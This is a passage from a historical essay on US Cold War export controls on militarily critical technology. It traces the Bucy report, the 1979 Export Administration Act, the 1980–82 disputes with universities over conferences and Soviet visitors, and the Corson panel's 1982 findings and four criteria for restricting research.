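The ranking was based on the judgement of people in industry, many of whom were well placed to know how difficult it is to teach another company a process. The mechanisms they ranked were those that came up most often in discussions with Eastern Europeans. But the report did not name any Soviet weapon that had improved because of one of the seventeen mechanisms, compare successful and unsuccessful transfers, or explain how the subcommittees had arrived at their ratings. The task force called the ranking "obviously arbitrary" and warned readers not to treat it as rigorously quantitative.

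The Bucy report gave great weight to the close agreement among its four subcommittees. Making jet engines is very different from making chips, so this agreement makes it less likely that the ranking reflected the peculiarities of one industry. It is weaker evidence that the ranking was correct, because the members had similar jobs and none of them could observe what happened inside a Soviet weapons plant after a deal.

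The companies also stood to gain, because fewer controls on products would have increased their sales and tighter controls on know-how would have protected them from new competitors. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and some firms would have lost money from them. In three of the four industries, the subcommittees found that companies were selling know-how their competitors regarded as proprietary, because they needed cash or hoped for exclusive access to a state-controlled market. Jet-engine makers had seemed to be an exception until what the task force called "a recent incident".

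Collins's work on the gas laser offers some independent support for the ranking, since he had no stake in export policy and also found that personal contact was essential. But he thought guests could pick up useful habits without either side noticing. The task force thought production know-how was "not likely to be transferred inadvertently", although it also warned companies to be careful during visits and when writing proposals. If Collins is right, a host can transfer useful know-how without meaning to, so the distinction between active and passive mechanisms probably understates how much guests can learn during a long visit.

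The Pentagon did not settle these questions over the next few years. Van Atta and colleagues wrote that the department could not set a different level of control for each mechanism because it lacked information on how effective each one was. Officials planned to collect this information during fiscal year 1981. By then, Congress had put much of the task force's approach into law.

### The law and the 700-page list

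In August 1977 the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, issued an interim policy that made critical technologies the focus of the Pentagon's export reviews and called for a list of them. The Bucy task force had wanted officials to concentrate on active mechanisms, but Brown's policy applied controls to a critical technology regardless of how it might leave the country. His examples included professional conferences, academic publications and the training of foreigners at American institutions. He told officials to consider how efficiently each method transferred technology, but this was hard to do without evidence.

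*Export Controls* (March 1979), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, described licensing as slow, uncertain and unaccountable. It also reported that America's CoCom partners were unhappy with the delays and the inflexible American position on what to control. The Defense Department was by then leading an effort to identify the most critical technologies.

That September the *Export Administration Act of 1979* made the list a legal requirement. The Secretary of Defense was to develop it with "primary emphasis" on arrays of design and manufacturing know-how, keystone equipment, and goods accompanied by sophisticated know-how. These categories matched the task force's almost word for word. Congress also adopted the task force's scepticism about safeguards, and told officials not to write regulations on the assumption that effective ones could be devised.

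The act contained several limits that should have kept the list short. An item belonged on it only if the controlled country lacked it and acquiring it would permit a significant advance in one of that country's military systems. National security controls were to cover only militarily critical goods and technologies, as far as the act's other purposes allowed. The president was generally not to control goods or technology freely available abroad in comparable quality and significant quantities, although he could make exceptions. The Defense Department had to publish a first version of the list by 1 October 1980. The list would then become part of the Commerce Department's control list, and the president would settle any disagreement between the two departments over its contents.

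But there was also pressure to make the list longer. Congress wanted it to be specific enough to guide every licensing official, and describing production methods in that much detail takes a lot of space. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Van Atta and colleagues suggested that it might be desirable to control technology that strengthened Soviet industry in general, as well as technology that gave the Soviets an advanced weapon. *Strategic Trade with Moscow*, a paper on the Polish crisis of the early 1980s from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the existing lists deficient and proposed adding trucks and pipeline equipment. Officials could also be blamed if something they left out later turned up in a Soviet weapon, while an unnecessary entry mostly hurt exporters.

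*Improving the Current System*, a chapter of the National Academies' Corson report, describes the draft list as about 700 pages long by 1982 and too unwieldy to guide controls on scientific communication. The task force had wanted to free officials from a long list of products so that they could look carefully at a few important transfers. Instead, officials got a second long list, and in the early 1980s the government had still not decided how to combine it with the first. Van Atta and colleagues considered attaching it as an appendix, dividing it among the existing entries, or replacing the old list.

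Part of the difficulty was that the task force was worried about how technology was transferred, which a list of technologies cannot easily capture. The same manufacturing process might be harmless when described in a brochure but valuable when taught in a two-year training programme. Somebody therefore still has to examine the relationship between donor and receiver.

The list survived for decades. Finkler, Boezer and colleagues (1990), in *Technology Transfer in a Changing National Security Environment*, described it as a technical reference for decisions ranging from individual licences to broad policy. They credited the Bucy report with directing the development of export controls since 1976, although they mistook the task force for a panel of the National Academy of Sciences. The GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006), however, concluded that the Pentagon's lists of critical technologies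 rarely informed export-control decisions. DefenceTalk's *DOD Assessment Needed to Determine Requirement for Critical Technologies List* reported that the Pentagon cut the programme's funding in 2011, from $4 million in earlier years, and that updates stopped.

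## Controls reach the universities, 1979–1982

When Harold Brown named conferences and the training of foreigners among the ways critical technology might leave the country, most universities had no reason to think the export rules would affect them. Although the rules had long defined "export" broadly enough to cover a conversation with a foreigner on American soil, the government had generally treated universities as exempt, as John Shattuck, a Harvard vice president, recalled in The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985).

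Between 1980 and 1982, officials began applying the rules to conferences, visitors and research papers, mostly by reading existing regulations more strictly. This had some precedent. A Commerce Department consultant told Physics Today in 1981 that scientists writing abroad had once been supposed to mark the envelope to show that the letter needed no export licence.

### What survived Afghanistan

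According to the Reagan Library's *Agreement with the USSR on Contacts, Exchanges and Cooperation*, talks on renewing the general exchange agreement had broken down before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the invasion ended them.

The exchanges shrank but did not stop. IREX continued to exchange students and scholars with the Soviet education ministry, and the two academies of sciences continued to exchange individual scientists despite the American academy's protest over Sakharov. Some of the eleven détente agreements also continued, including the one on science and technology, which lasted until 1982. According to a government memorandum held by the Reagan Library, an American participant in a polymer concrete project under that agreement used information from the project to win a contract for building MX missile bases. The contract does not prove that the project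 strengthened the missile force, but this is a rare documented case of knowledge from an exchange reaching a weapons programme, and the knowledge went from the Soviet Union to the United States.

Americans were now cutting contacts for two reasons. Scientists who stayed away were protesting Soviet repression, and the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe recorded that Representative George Brown responded to Sakharov's treatment by introducing a bill to limit exchanges. The Commerce, State and Defense departments were worried about technology transfer, and their restrictions also affected scientists who wanted to keep working with Soviet colleagues.

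### Bubble memories and open meetings

Early in 1980 the American Vacuum Society was preparing the first international conference on making magnetic bubble memories, which store data as tiny magnetised regions in a thin film. Physics Today's *How will revisions to export regulations affect research?* (1982) reports that the Commerce Department required an export licence for the meeting and got the organisers to withdraw their invitations to scientists from the Soviet bloc. At about the same time, the State Department refused visas on similar grounds to Soviet scientists due at a conference on lasers and fusion. The Corson panel's intelligence group later wrote that the government had not yet denied visas over technology loss. The group may not have known about this case, or may have meant only longer visits.

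Whether a conference needed a licence depended largely on whether it was "open". As Physics Today explained in June 1981, the Commerce Department considered a meeting open if anyone could attend and the speakers had published their material or were going to. The Vacuum Society seldom published proceedings, so its meetings could fail this test even if anyone could attend. In the autumn of 1980, FBI agents questioned two organisers of the society's national symposium to find out whether it qualified. The symposium did qualify, because it was one of the few meetings for which the society published proceedings.

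The society wanted the government to exempt anything said aloud at a public meeting. It argued that companies rarely reveal detailed manufacturing methods at conferences, because their competitors are listening, and that other useful results are soon published anyway. It also objected that the rules made organisers liable for what speakers said. In April 1981 Norman Ramsey, who chaired the governing board of the American Institute of Physics, asked President Reagan to define an open meeting more precisely and to make each speaker responsible for his own talk.

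Frank Carlucci, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, later explained that officials had acted on their concerns about bubble memories after learning that a Hungarian physicist, Gyorgy Zimmer, had passed the Soviets knowledge of the technology from his frequent visits to American laboratories. If so, the leak came through the kind of repeated personal contact that the Bucy task force had ranked near the top of its list. This was a good reason to scrutinize laboratory visits, but a weaker reason to bar people from lectures.

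### The chip programme and the presidents' protest

In the autumn of 1980, the Commerce Department warned Cornell University about an East European visitor due in its electrical engineering department. Cornell would have to guarantee that the visitor learned only what was already public, and it would need a licence to discuss any research paid for by government or industry. The university thought enforcing these conditions would be difficult and unfair, so it withdrew the invitation.

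On 12 December the Defense Department wrote to everyone working on its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which aimed to develop faster chips. Congress had directed that the programme follow ITAR, the arms-export rules. Larry Sumney, the programme's director, wanted to review papers on making or using the chips before publication. He left basic research generally uncontrolled, but wrote that his office would prefer only American citizens to take part in it. The American Institute of Physics estimated that a third of that year's new physics graduate students were not American citizens.

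The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested to the secretaries of commerce, state and defense on 27 February 1981. In the National Academies' *Letter from Five University Presidents* (1982), they warned that under the new reading of the rules, professors in many technical fields could not lecture with a foreign student in the room or hire foreigners for their laboratories. They said universities lacked the staff and structure to enforce such limits, and that many of their scientists would change fields rather than accept them, costing American industry both the research and the graduates. The presidents thought restricting communication would damage the system that had produced the American lead.

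They accepted some secrecy and suggested that the Defense Department keep the most sensitive parts of the chip programme in its own classified facilities and leave unclassified university work alone.

The presidents wrote that a useful engineering course could not separate basic research from the design and fabrication of devices, because companies wanted graduates with hands-on experience. This made Sumney's distinction hard to apply, but it could also support the case for controls, since a foreign student in such a course might pick up the know-how that officials most wanted to protect.

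Sumney replied that the universities had little to fear, since all their VHSIC work so far counted as basic research. He added that professors who consulted for companies seemed to have no trouble keeping commercial secrets. This is a fair point, but a consultant chooses to do confidential work outside his teaching, whereas the new rules could restrict who was allowed into his classroom.

### Letters about visitors

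The State Department had for some time been writing to the hosts of visitors from communist countries. In April 1981 it asked MIT's physics department what equipment a Chinese scholar would use, what trips were planned, and how the scholar compared with American students.

On 30 September, Keith Powell of the State Department wrote to a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota about Qi Yulu, a Chinese scholar in his department. The government was worried about software with military uses. In the letter, which the National Academies reprinted, Powell suggested that Qi mostly take courses and do very little applied research. He said Qi should see no source code, no design data for computer hardware, and no unpublished government-funded work. Powell also wanted to know in advance if Qi planned to visit any industrial or research facility.

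The university's president, Peter Magrath, answered that Minnesota did no classified research but had unpublished government-funded research across campus. He said he did not know what the department meant by "minimal" involvement or by applied research. If he had to report every visit to a research facility, he said, he would have to either confine Qi to the student union or contact Washington several times a day.

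Powell wrote back that Magrath had misunderstood him. He said he had been unable to reach Qi's host by telephone and wanted to find out whether the export rules applied. He described the restrictions as interim suggestions and said Qi was responsible for reporting his own travel. He also said he had changed the format of his office's letters because of the complaint. Magrath still refused to supply details of Qi's studies. He cited state and federal privacy laws and asked the department to name any specific legal authority that overrode them. The published correspondence ends there, in December 1981.

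Soviet visitors under the interacademy exchange faced firmer conditions. The State Department approved Mikhail Gololobov, from a Moscow chemistry institute, on condition that he see no work funded by the Defense Department. If he went to MIT, he was also to stay away from genetic engineering and research on nutrition and food supplements. Nevin Scrimshaw, the professor who would have hosted him there, called the nutrition condition "so outrageous as to be incredible". MIT's provost, Francis Low, told Frank Press, now the president of the National Academy of Sciences, that MIT could neither accept the restrictions nor enforce them. By then the dispute was mostly one of principle, because Gololobov was to spend all three months at Purdue University and would go to MIT only if he stayed longer.

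Restrictions disrupted the visit of Nikolay Umnov more. Umnov, a Soviet specialist in robots, was to spend three months at four universities. The Associated Press's *Universities Rebuff State Department Restrictions on Soviet Visitor* (1982) reports that the State Department would let him study the mechanical theory of how robots move, but not their control units or programming. He could see only published work and could not visit companies. A spokeswoman justified the limits by citing the risk of technology transfer and the government's funding of the trip. Stanford refused the conditions and lost the visit. Wisconsin planned to withdraw its acceptance. At Ohio State, where Umnov was to spend six weeks, his host would accept restrictions for only two or three days.

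Bernard Roth, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, called the restrictions absurd. He said that Americans who knew anything about these machines had learned from the Russians. The academy stopped distributing the State Department's conditions to hosts on 19 January 1982, the day Low raised MIT's objections with Press.

### Papers withdrawn in San Diego

The largest intervention came in August 1982. The Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers was about to open an international meeting in San Diego, with 626 papers on subjects such as laser communications and infrared optics. The night before, the Commerce Department warned the society's officers by telegram that some talks might break the export rules.

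The next morning, Defense Department representatives called speakers one by one to a hotel room, according to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (1983). They asked whether the department had paid for the work and whether the speaker had clearance for the paper. One engineer said nobody told him to withdraw, but he pulled his presentations when he thought about the penalties. Speakers withdrew more than 150 papers, about a quarter of the programme.

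The Defense Department had a stronger claim over the withdrawn papers than over Qi or Umnov. The National Academies panel noted that most came from government employees or from work the department had funded, and that some authors may have broken their contracts by not getting clearance. But this also made the timing harder to defend, since the officials who funded the work could have reviewed it months earlier. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called the incident "unfortunate and ill-timed".

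Some Pentagon officials thought such interventions were worthwhile. The Tribune's *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* quoted Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, who said officials in his department felt that stopping papers had averted "a significant security disaster". They disputed the authors' claims that the papers were basic research. Outsiders could not judge who was right without knowing what was in the papers.

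In September, the Pentagon's head of research, Richard DeLauer, ordered that new and renewed contracts for basic research require scientists to submit papers before publication, "for comment and not for approval". The Optical Society of America lost several papers from a meeting in Tucson that November, Physics Today reported. It then lost a session on military uses of optical fibres, planned for New Orleans in February 1983, after the Army labelled one paper sensitive. In the exhibition hall at the New Orleans meeting, Hughes Aircraft displayed its optical-fibre system, which could be used with an anti-tank missile, and the Army command that had labelled the paper did not complain.

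### Carlucci's cases

The government's most detailed public evidence against the exchanges was a letter from Carlucci that *Science* printed on 8 January 1982. Carlucci was replying to the magazine's executive officer, who had objected to a Pentagon brochure, *Soviet Military Power*, because it seemed to him hostile to scientific exchange in general. The executive officer argued that contact had shown Americans how good Soviet research was in fields such as metallurgy and theoretical physics, and that nobody wanted exchanges in security-related subjects. The CIA's *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982) reproduces Carlucci's letter.

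Carlucci agreed that Soviet basic research was mostly excellent. The Soviets were weak at putting technology into production, he wrote, so they used the exchanges to get help with applied military work. He named three visitors:

- **S. A. Gubin** studied the technology of fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel mixed with air, at a leading American university in 1976–77. His professor advised the US Navy on such weapons. Gubin also ordered numerous documents on the subject from the government's technical information service.
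- **K. H. Rozhdestvensky** wrote a research paper on vehicles that fly just above a surface on a cushion of air. American officials learned of its subject only several months after he had left.
- **T. K. Bachman**, a psychologist, studied how people work with machines. American researchers thought this directly applicable to the displays that show data to a weapon's operator. Bachman attended conferences with demonstrations of work funded by the Defense Department.

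Gubin's is the strongest case, because his subject was a weapon and Carlucci stated that he went home to continue developing it. Three months later the CIA was a little less sure, writing that a man who must be Gubin "almost certainly" returned to work on related weapons. If Gubin was already a specialist, the visit may have saved him time, but neither Carlucci nor the CIA estimated how much. Anyone in the world could order the documents he bought. The State Department had also let him in, so his case shows a failure of screening as much as the danger of exchanges.

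The other two cases show only that a visitor had a chance to learn something useful. Carlucci himself said the Soviets had been trying to build Rozhdestvensky's type of vehicle for years.

Carlucci also described joint projects in which the Soviets took more than they gave. The United States ended an exchange on chemical catalysts in 1980 because it was learning almost nothing. In another project, an American government scientist blocked work on how metals stretch and crack, and later found that the Soviets had obtained the information through a new topic on corrosion. On magnetohydrodynamics, Carlucci mentioned the magnet and channel details the Americans had supplied, but not the benefits to American engineers Press had described.

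His figures on nominees are more worrying. In the IREX exchange of graduate students and young faculty, reviewers each year recommended refusing or significantly changing at least half of the Soviet proposals. Of 25 scientists the Soviet Academy nominated in 1980, 11 (44 percent) proposed topics that carried a significant risk of losing critical technology. These rates are far above COMEX's 2 or 3 percent, probably because COMEX's figure covered every programme it screened, while Carlucci picked out long research stays by Soviet scientists, which carried the most risk. His figures also count Soviet proposals before officials refused or changed them, so they are weak evidence of what visitors took home.

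### The CIA's report of April 1982

In April 1982 the CIA published an unclassified study of the whole Soviet effort, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). It covers Soviet weapons much more fully than Carlucci's letter does. The accuracy of Soviet missiles, for instance, depended on gyroscopes with very precise small bearings. In the 1970s the Soviet Union legally bought American grinding machines that could make such bearings in quantity. The CIA thought that Soviet factories could probably have made good enough bearings on their own machines by discarding an abnormally large number of bad ones, but that this would have taken longer.

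The report gives many other examples. The Soviets had bought two enormous floating dry docks for civilian use and then given them to the navy. They had obtained hundreds of pieces of chip-making equipment, often through dummy companies, and had modelled a family of computers on IBM's. William Bell, an American radar engineer in financial trouble, had sold more than twenty secret reports to a Polish intelligence officer for about $110,000.

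The CIA attributed none of these gains to a visiting scientist or student. On exchanges, it mainly described what visitors wanted to study. In each of the previous two years, more than a third of the fifty or so proposals in IREX's programme for students and young faculty had been completely unacceptable. The agency thought many visitors in fields such as lasers and computing would probably work on military programmes when they got home. That was a reasonable inference from their backgrounds, but the agency's only example of a visitor who went on to weapons work was the fuel-air explosives specialist.

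The report suggests two reasons not to dismiss the exchanges as a source of losses. The first is that the Soviets often needed to combine legal and illegal acquisitions to get a complete capability, so a small piece from a university could matter. The second is that Soviet-bloc intelligence services had put more emphasis since the late 1970s on new technologies from universities and research centres. If so, past losses were a poor guide to future ones.

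### What Inman's 70 percent counted

In January 1982, Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, warned the American Association for the Advancement of Science that scientists' desire to publish freely was bound to conflict with the government's need to protect some information. That spring he gave the best-known figures on the outflow of technology, telling a House hearing that espionage accounted for 70 percent of it, according to the press report *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology*. He attributed a small part of the rest to scientists' failure to keep sensitive work secret.

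Inman was more exact before a Senate subcommittee on 11 May. He testified that Soviet and East European intelligence services accounted for about 70 percent of acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology (Inman 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*). Most of the remaining 20 to 30 percent came from legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations, and "only a small percentage" came from direct technical exchanges by scientists and students.

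Scientists could cite Inman's figures as proof that they were not the problem, and the figures do make it hard to argue that exchanges were a main source of Soviet military technology. Inman had no obvious reason to play down the danger, since he was asking researchers to accept some restraint. But his categories do not correspond exactly to the issues in the dispute over universities.

The 70 percent figure is based on who collected the technology, not where it came from or whether it was stolen. Inman said that the intelligence services used overt as well as secret methods, so the figure would include an unclassified report that a KGB officer picked up. It would presumably also include anything an officer got from a university laboratory, so some losses from campuses may be part of the 70 percent.

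Inman also did not say how small the "small percentage" was, or whether he meant a percentage of all acquisitions or of the remaining 20 to 30 percent. If most of that remainder came from other routes, exchanges accounted for less than 15 percent of all acquisitions. If exchanges made up a tenth of the remainder, they accounted for 2 or 3 percent of the total.

| Assumed share of the remainder | If the remainder is 20% | If the remainder is 30% |
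|---|---|---|
| Just under half (the most his wording allows) | just under 10% of all acquisitions | just under 15% |
| One tenth (invented for illustration) | 2% | 3% |

A count of acquisitions also captures documents and machines better than know-how. An analyst can list a stolen blueprint or a grinding machine, but not what a visitor learns in a year at a laboratory bench. Inman did not explain how his analysts had dealt with this, or whether they gave more weight to more important acquisitions. The Pentagon later had Soviet records to check such estimates against.

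### The officials' case and the scientists' reply

The best argument for new controls was that, if Soviet collectors were turning to universities, officials who waited for proof of a military gain would act too late. This argument did not require evidence that universities had already leaked a great deal. In fields such as microelectronics, academic research was getting closer to use in weapons and factories. Much of it had both civilian and military uses, and industry paid for a growing share, so the government could not protect it through classification or its own contracts. Bohdan Denysyk of the Commerce Department told Physics Today that nobody was stopping scientists from discussing unclassified work: "we are just trying to prevent it from getting into certain hands".

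This was hard to do on a campus or at an international meeting, where researchers could usually keep information from a few people only by keeping it from everyone. At San Diego, officials worried about Soviet and East European visitors ended up depriving the whole audience of the papers. Robert Frosch, a former head of NASA, accepted the need for some controls but thought that trying to control things without defining them precisely could hurt national security.

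Scientists outside the United States had another complaint. John Valleau, a chemist at the University of Toronto, asked in Science for Peace's *The Reaganization Of Research* (1983) whether the controls were aimed as much at industrial competitors such as Japan, Germany and Canada as at the Soviet military. He offered no direct evidence of this motive, but a preference for American citizens in basic research would exclude Canadians as well as Russians.

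The legal basis was also uncertain. In a case against Edler Industries, a federal appeals court had rejected, on constitutional grounds, a broad application of ITAR to technical information. Commerce and State were both rewriting their rules in 1982, and some agencies wanted tighter control of publications and conferences. Earlier drafts of President Reagan's order on classification had left out the exemption for basic research. The final order included it, but the physicist Edward Gerjuoy pointed out that officials might still treat work as applied when physicists considered it basic.

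Inman himself distrusted regulation because he thought governments never regulate subtly or make the exceptions they need to. He wanted scientists to restrain themselves, as some cryptography researchers had done by agreeing to submit papers for voluntary review before publication. Gerjuoy (1981), writing as chairman of the American Physical Society's panel on public affairs, had taken a compatible position, that if the government could demonstrate a need for more controls, it should draft them with working scientists and universities. The National Academy of Sciences brought the two sides together in 1982 by appointing the panel under Dale Corson.

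## The Corson report of 1982

The Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences agreed in March 1982 that a panel should examine whether other countries were gaining a military advantage from American research. The department helped pay for the study, along with the National Science Foundation, three scientific societies and the Academy. According to the National Academies, the panel was to compare what the Soviet military got from American research with what it got in other ways, such as buying hardware. It was also to look closely at two or three fields, possibly including cryptology, high-speed chips and artificial intelligence.

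The panel had nineteen members, including its chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. According to Corson's February 1983 article *What price security?*, the members included six current or former university presidents and four executives of high-technology companies. Others had worked on the government's side of such disputes. William Perry had run research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Samuel Phillips had directed the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes. The university members had an interest in finding that universities leaked little. Perry and Phillips had less reason to want that result, and the panel was unanimous, so its conclusions are hard to dismiss as self-serving.

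Every member held at least a secret-level clearance, and the whole panel heard three secret briefings from intelligence officials. Six members with the highest clearances, including Phillips and John Deutch, a former under secretary of energy, questioned the agencies at two further meetings. They examined only what had already leaked and left the full panel to consider whether controls should be tighter or looser.

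### What the agencies had found

The agencies had plenty of evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to collect American science. Tens of thousands of Soviet employees, perhaps as many as 100,000, sifted unclassified foreign publications, and the KGB had hundreds of "scientific officers" abroad. Deutch and colleagues reported that a small percentage of the several thousand Soviets who came to the United States on exchanges each year had known intelligence connections. Intelligence tasks were significantly more common among the scientific visitors. Officials had identified "a substantial number" of visitors with such tasks in IREX's programme for graduate students and young faculty, but the unclassified memorandum gives no figure. The term "intelligence tasks" could describe both the work of a trained officer and that of a physicist whose ministry had given him a list of questions.

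Almost all the specific evidence of collection on American campuses concerned visitors who had abused their position as guests. Deutch and colleagues sorted the abuses into four grades, from least to most severe:

1. The visitor's work went beyond the agreed field of study.
2. The visitor could not account for his time, or spent too much of it in the library on unrelated subjects.
3. The visitor tried to get around the restrictions on his itinerary, whether or not he succeeded.
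4. The visitor did something clearly illegal, such as using an intelligence "drop" or trying to examine secure containers.

The National Academies panel heard of only one or two clearly illegal incidents. It also noted that the reported abuses had not clearly threatened American security.

These grades measure how badly a visitor broke the rules, not how much he learned. A visitor who slipped away to look at a factory might have seen nothing useful, while one who spent nine months on an approved semiconductor project could have gone home with valuable know-how without breaking any rule. The agencies also worried about the second kind of visitor, but a list of abuses would not include him.

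The panel had no doubt that open communication had carried a great deal of basic science to the Soviet Union. More information flowed east than west, but Deutch and colleagues thought this was natural when the United States led in most fields and published openly. They could not trace the imbalance to targeted collection. They had also seen no meaningful intelligence on how well the Soviets turned collected material to military use, and they doubted that using large numbers of readers was an efficient way to do it.

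The agencies had documented some serious losses of military technology, but none had occurred through open scientific communication. When the panel asked about universities, none of the agencies' representatives could give specific evidence of damage to national security. None of the abuses had led to a known improvement in an identifiable Soviet weapon.

This finding is compatible with Carlucci's example of S. A. Gubin, the fuel-air explosives specialist, because nobody had shown publicly that his visit improved a Soviet weapon or made one ready sooner.

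### How Soviet science fed weapons design

The panel commissioned a RAND study of how science reached Soviet weapons designers, to help it judge what Soviet scientists' contacts were worth to the military. The study, *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1982), found that designers had strong reasons to avoid new technology. They could not rely on unfamiliar suppliers, handbooks limited their choice of components and manufacturing techniques, and the military could insist that they deliver exactly what they had promised. So the safest course was to build new weapons out of existing parts.

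The SA-6 anti-aircraft missile illustrates why Soviet designers were unlikely to put a new result from an American laboratory straight into a weapon. American specialists who examined one found that its engine had no fuel pumps, sensors or fuel-control system. This made the missile simple and effective, though it performed less well away from the speed and altitude its designers had optimised it for. It also shared components with several other Soviet missiles that had entered service over more than a decade.

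Soviet weapons were becoming more complicated. The T-64 tank of the late 1960s had a new engine, new armour, a new fire-control system and an automatic loader, and some carried a laser range finder and a digital computer. The defence ministries' own institutes could no longer supply all the science such systems needed. Since the late 1960s the government had also encouraged civilian institutes to take on contract research, and military clients could get them scarce equipment. According to counts based on reports from Soviet émigré scientists, almost half of the Soviet Academy's research institutes had done some military work.

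The civilian institutes mostly contributed before a weapons project formally began, by testing whether an idea was feasible and reducing the risk of using it. They also worked on very large projects such as high-energy lasers. Alexander concluded that Soviet scientists' contacts with the West had become more likely to help the military than twenty years earlier.

The panel cited his study in arguing that information from universities would seldom improve Soviet weapons quickly, but said much less about the growing ties between science and the military that the study also described. The two halves of the study are consistent if one separates the near term from the long term. A scientist who brought home a new idea could help his institute's military clients, but a cautious designer might wait years before using it.

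Alexander also found that Soviet scientists with close ties to military research could almost never travel abroad. A visitor was therefore unlikely to come directly from a secret weapons project. He might still tell colleagues at home what he had learned, but secrecy between Soviet institutes would have limited how far it spread.

Alexander had no time for new research and drew on earlier studies, many of which depended on émigrés' accounts. He warned that nobody knew much about how science becomes useful products in any country, and that information about the Soviet military was even less complete.

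### Why the negative finding was ambiguous

The panel called its failure to find damage "open to varying interpretations", because the evidence was incomplete and anecdotal. The government had only begun to study the problem systematically. The interagency committee responsible for it received its assignment in late 1981. By mid-1982 it was still mostly collecting incidents and had not organised them to show how much leaked through each channel.

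The agencies had also concentrated on larger channels, such as espionage and illegal trade. Deutch and colleagues compared searching for losses through universities to looking for a needle in a haystack. Visitors from communist countries were an exception, because COMEX had been watching them since the 1950s. If these visitors had regularly carried home important weapons technology, the agencies would have been more likely to notice than if it had leaked through a journal article.

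COMEX's work also makes the finding harder to interpret. Deutch and colleagues thought losses through personal contact had been limited partly because officials reviewed proposed visits and changed or refused the risky ones. If so, the record shows that screened exchanges had done little traceable harm, but it doesn't show whether exchanges would have been harmless without screening.

A scientist could therefore reasonably say that several intelligence agencies had looked for damage and found none. An official could reply that they had not looked very hard, that a successful transfer of know-how would leave few traces, and that screening had prevented the worst cases. The panel took a position between these two. It was confident that open scientific communication had caused fewer significant losses than other channels, and judged that such communication posed no "material danger" in the near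 term. It did not claim that nothing had leaked or that the risk would stay low.

### Security by accomplishment

The National Academies panel had to decide what to do without knowing how much had leaked. It chose "security by accomplishment", a strategy of staying ahead by advancing quickly rather than by keeping others from learning. The panel accepted that this would give the Soviet Union some useful science, but thought the risk worth taking because American companies and military laboratories could turn new science into technology faster than Soviet ones.

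Controls on scientific communication help the United States only if they slow Soviet progress by more than they slow American progress. As a hypothetical example, suppose that with open communication American technology improves by 10 points a year and Soviet technology by 8, so the American lead grows by 2 points a year. If controls cut these rates to 8 and 7, the lead would grow by only 1 point a year. If controls instead cut the rates to 8 and 4, the lead would grow by 4 points a year, and secrecy would be the better policy.

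The panel had several reasons to think that controls on university research would fail this test. Researchers would lose outside criticism and might miss a method from an unrelated field that would solve their problem. Good scientists and students might avoid a field in which they could not publish freely. The Soviets could still acquire technology through espionage, legal purchases and suppliers in other countries. Controls on basic research would have to cover very large areas of science, because nobody can predict which results will matter in ten or twenty years.

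Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. The panel thought that the most important fact about a technology is often that it exists. Once the United States had used an atomic bomb, trained scientists elsewhere could guess its basic character from known theory, and their governments could confidently invest in building one. Putting the theory into practice was much harder.

The panel cited the transistor as evidence that openness could be beneficial. Information about it circulated freely in the early 1950s, and the American electronics and computer industries went on to lead the world. The example shows that a country can share information and still extend its lead, but a single success does not show what would have happened under tighter controls.

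The panel did not measure how much controls slowed either country, and it complained that no government agency was responsible for collecting data on what controls cost. It also left a gap in its argument about absorption, because it had not been able to examine a claim that the Soviets redesigned their weapons more often than the Americans did and so might put new technology into service sooner. Some people had made this claim to the panel, which said it deserved study. Alexander's account of cautious Soviet designers makes the claim less worrying, but he did not compare how quickly the two countries fielded new technology.

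### Four criteria

The panel recommended no restrictions on most university research, basic or applied. It thought the government should consider classifying work it funded that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. It also identified a small grey area of research that was too sensitive to be fully open but not suited to classification.

An official could restrict research only if it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

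- **Speed.** The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and its application.
- **Use.** The technology has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- **Advantage.** Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- **Source.** The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

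Each criterion excludes research that would not be worth restricting. If a field moves slowly, the Soviets probably know most of it already. If work has no military use and reveals nothing about production, it will not help them build weapons. If the advantage to the Soviets is small or distant, it is unlikely to justify the damage to American science. And if a Swiss laboratory is free to share the same information, restricting an American one achieves little. The emphasis on production techniques follows the Bucy report's view that manufacturing know-how is the most valuable thing to protect.

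The panel's example of a possible grey area was work on large-scale integrated circuits, chips that hold very many components. It expected university research on these chips to merge with the development of manufacturing processes. Its examples of overreach, taken from the Pentagon's draft list of militarily critical technologies, included rare-earth magnet materials such as samarium cobalt. The panel did not apply the criteria one by one to either case, but its descriptions allow readers to do so.

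| Criterion | Large-scale integrated circuits | Rare-earth magnet materials |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Met: laboratory work can lead directly to a production process | Doubtful: manufacturers already make the magnets routinely |
| Use | Met: the chips have civilian and military uses, and the research may produce a manufacturing "recipe" | Partly: some weapons need the magnets, but only research on production would count |
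| Advantage | Met if the process is better than those the Soviets already have | Doubtful: no obvious near-term gain |
| Source | Met only if other countries lack the process or protect it equally well | Not met: companies use the materials in several parts of the world |
| Result | Grey area if the last two criteria hold | No restriction |

The magnets fail the source criterion, which is enough to decide the case, so an official would not have to settle the doubtful entries. The chips are harder to judge. According to the CIA, the Soviet bloc had already acquired enough Western processes and equipment to meet all its military's microelectronics needs, if it combined them. A university process would therefore have to be a real improvement to give the Soviets a significant advantage. An official would also need to know whether laboratories in Japan or Western Europe had the same process. The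 panel noted that CoCom's members varied widely in how hard they tried to stop leaks.

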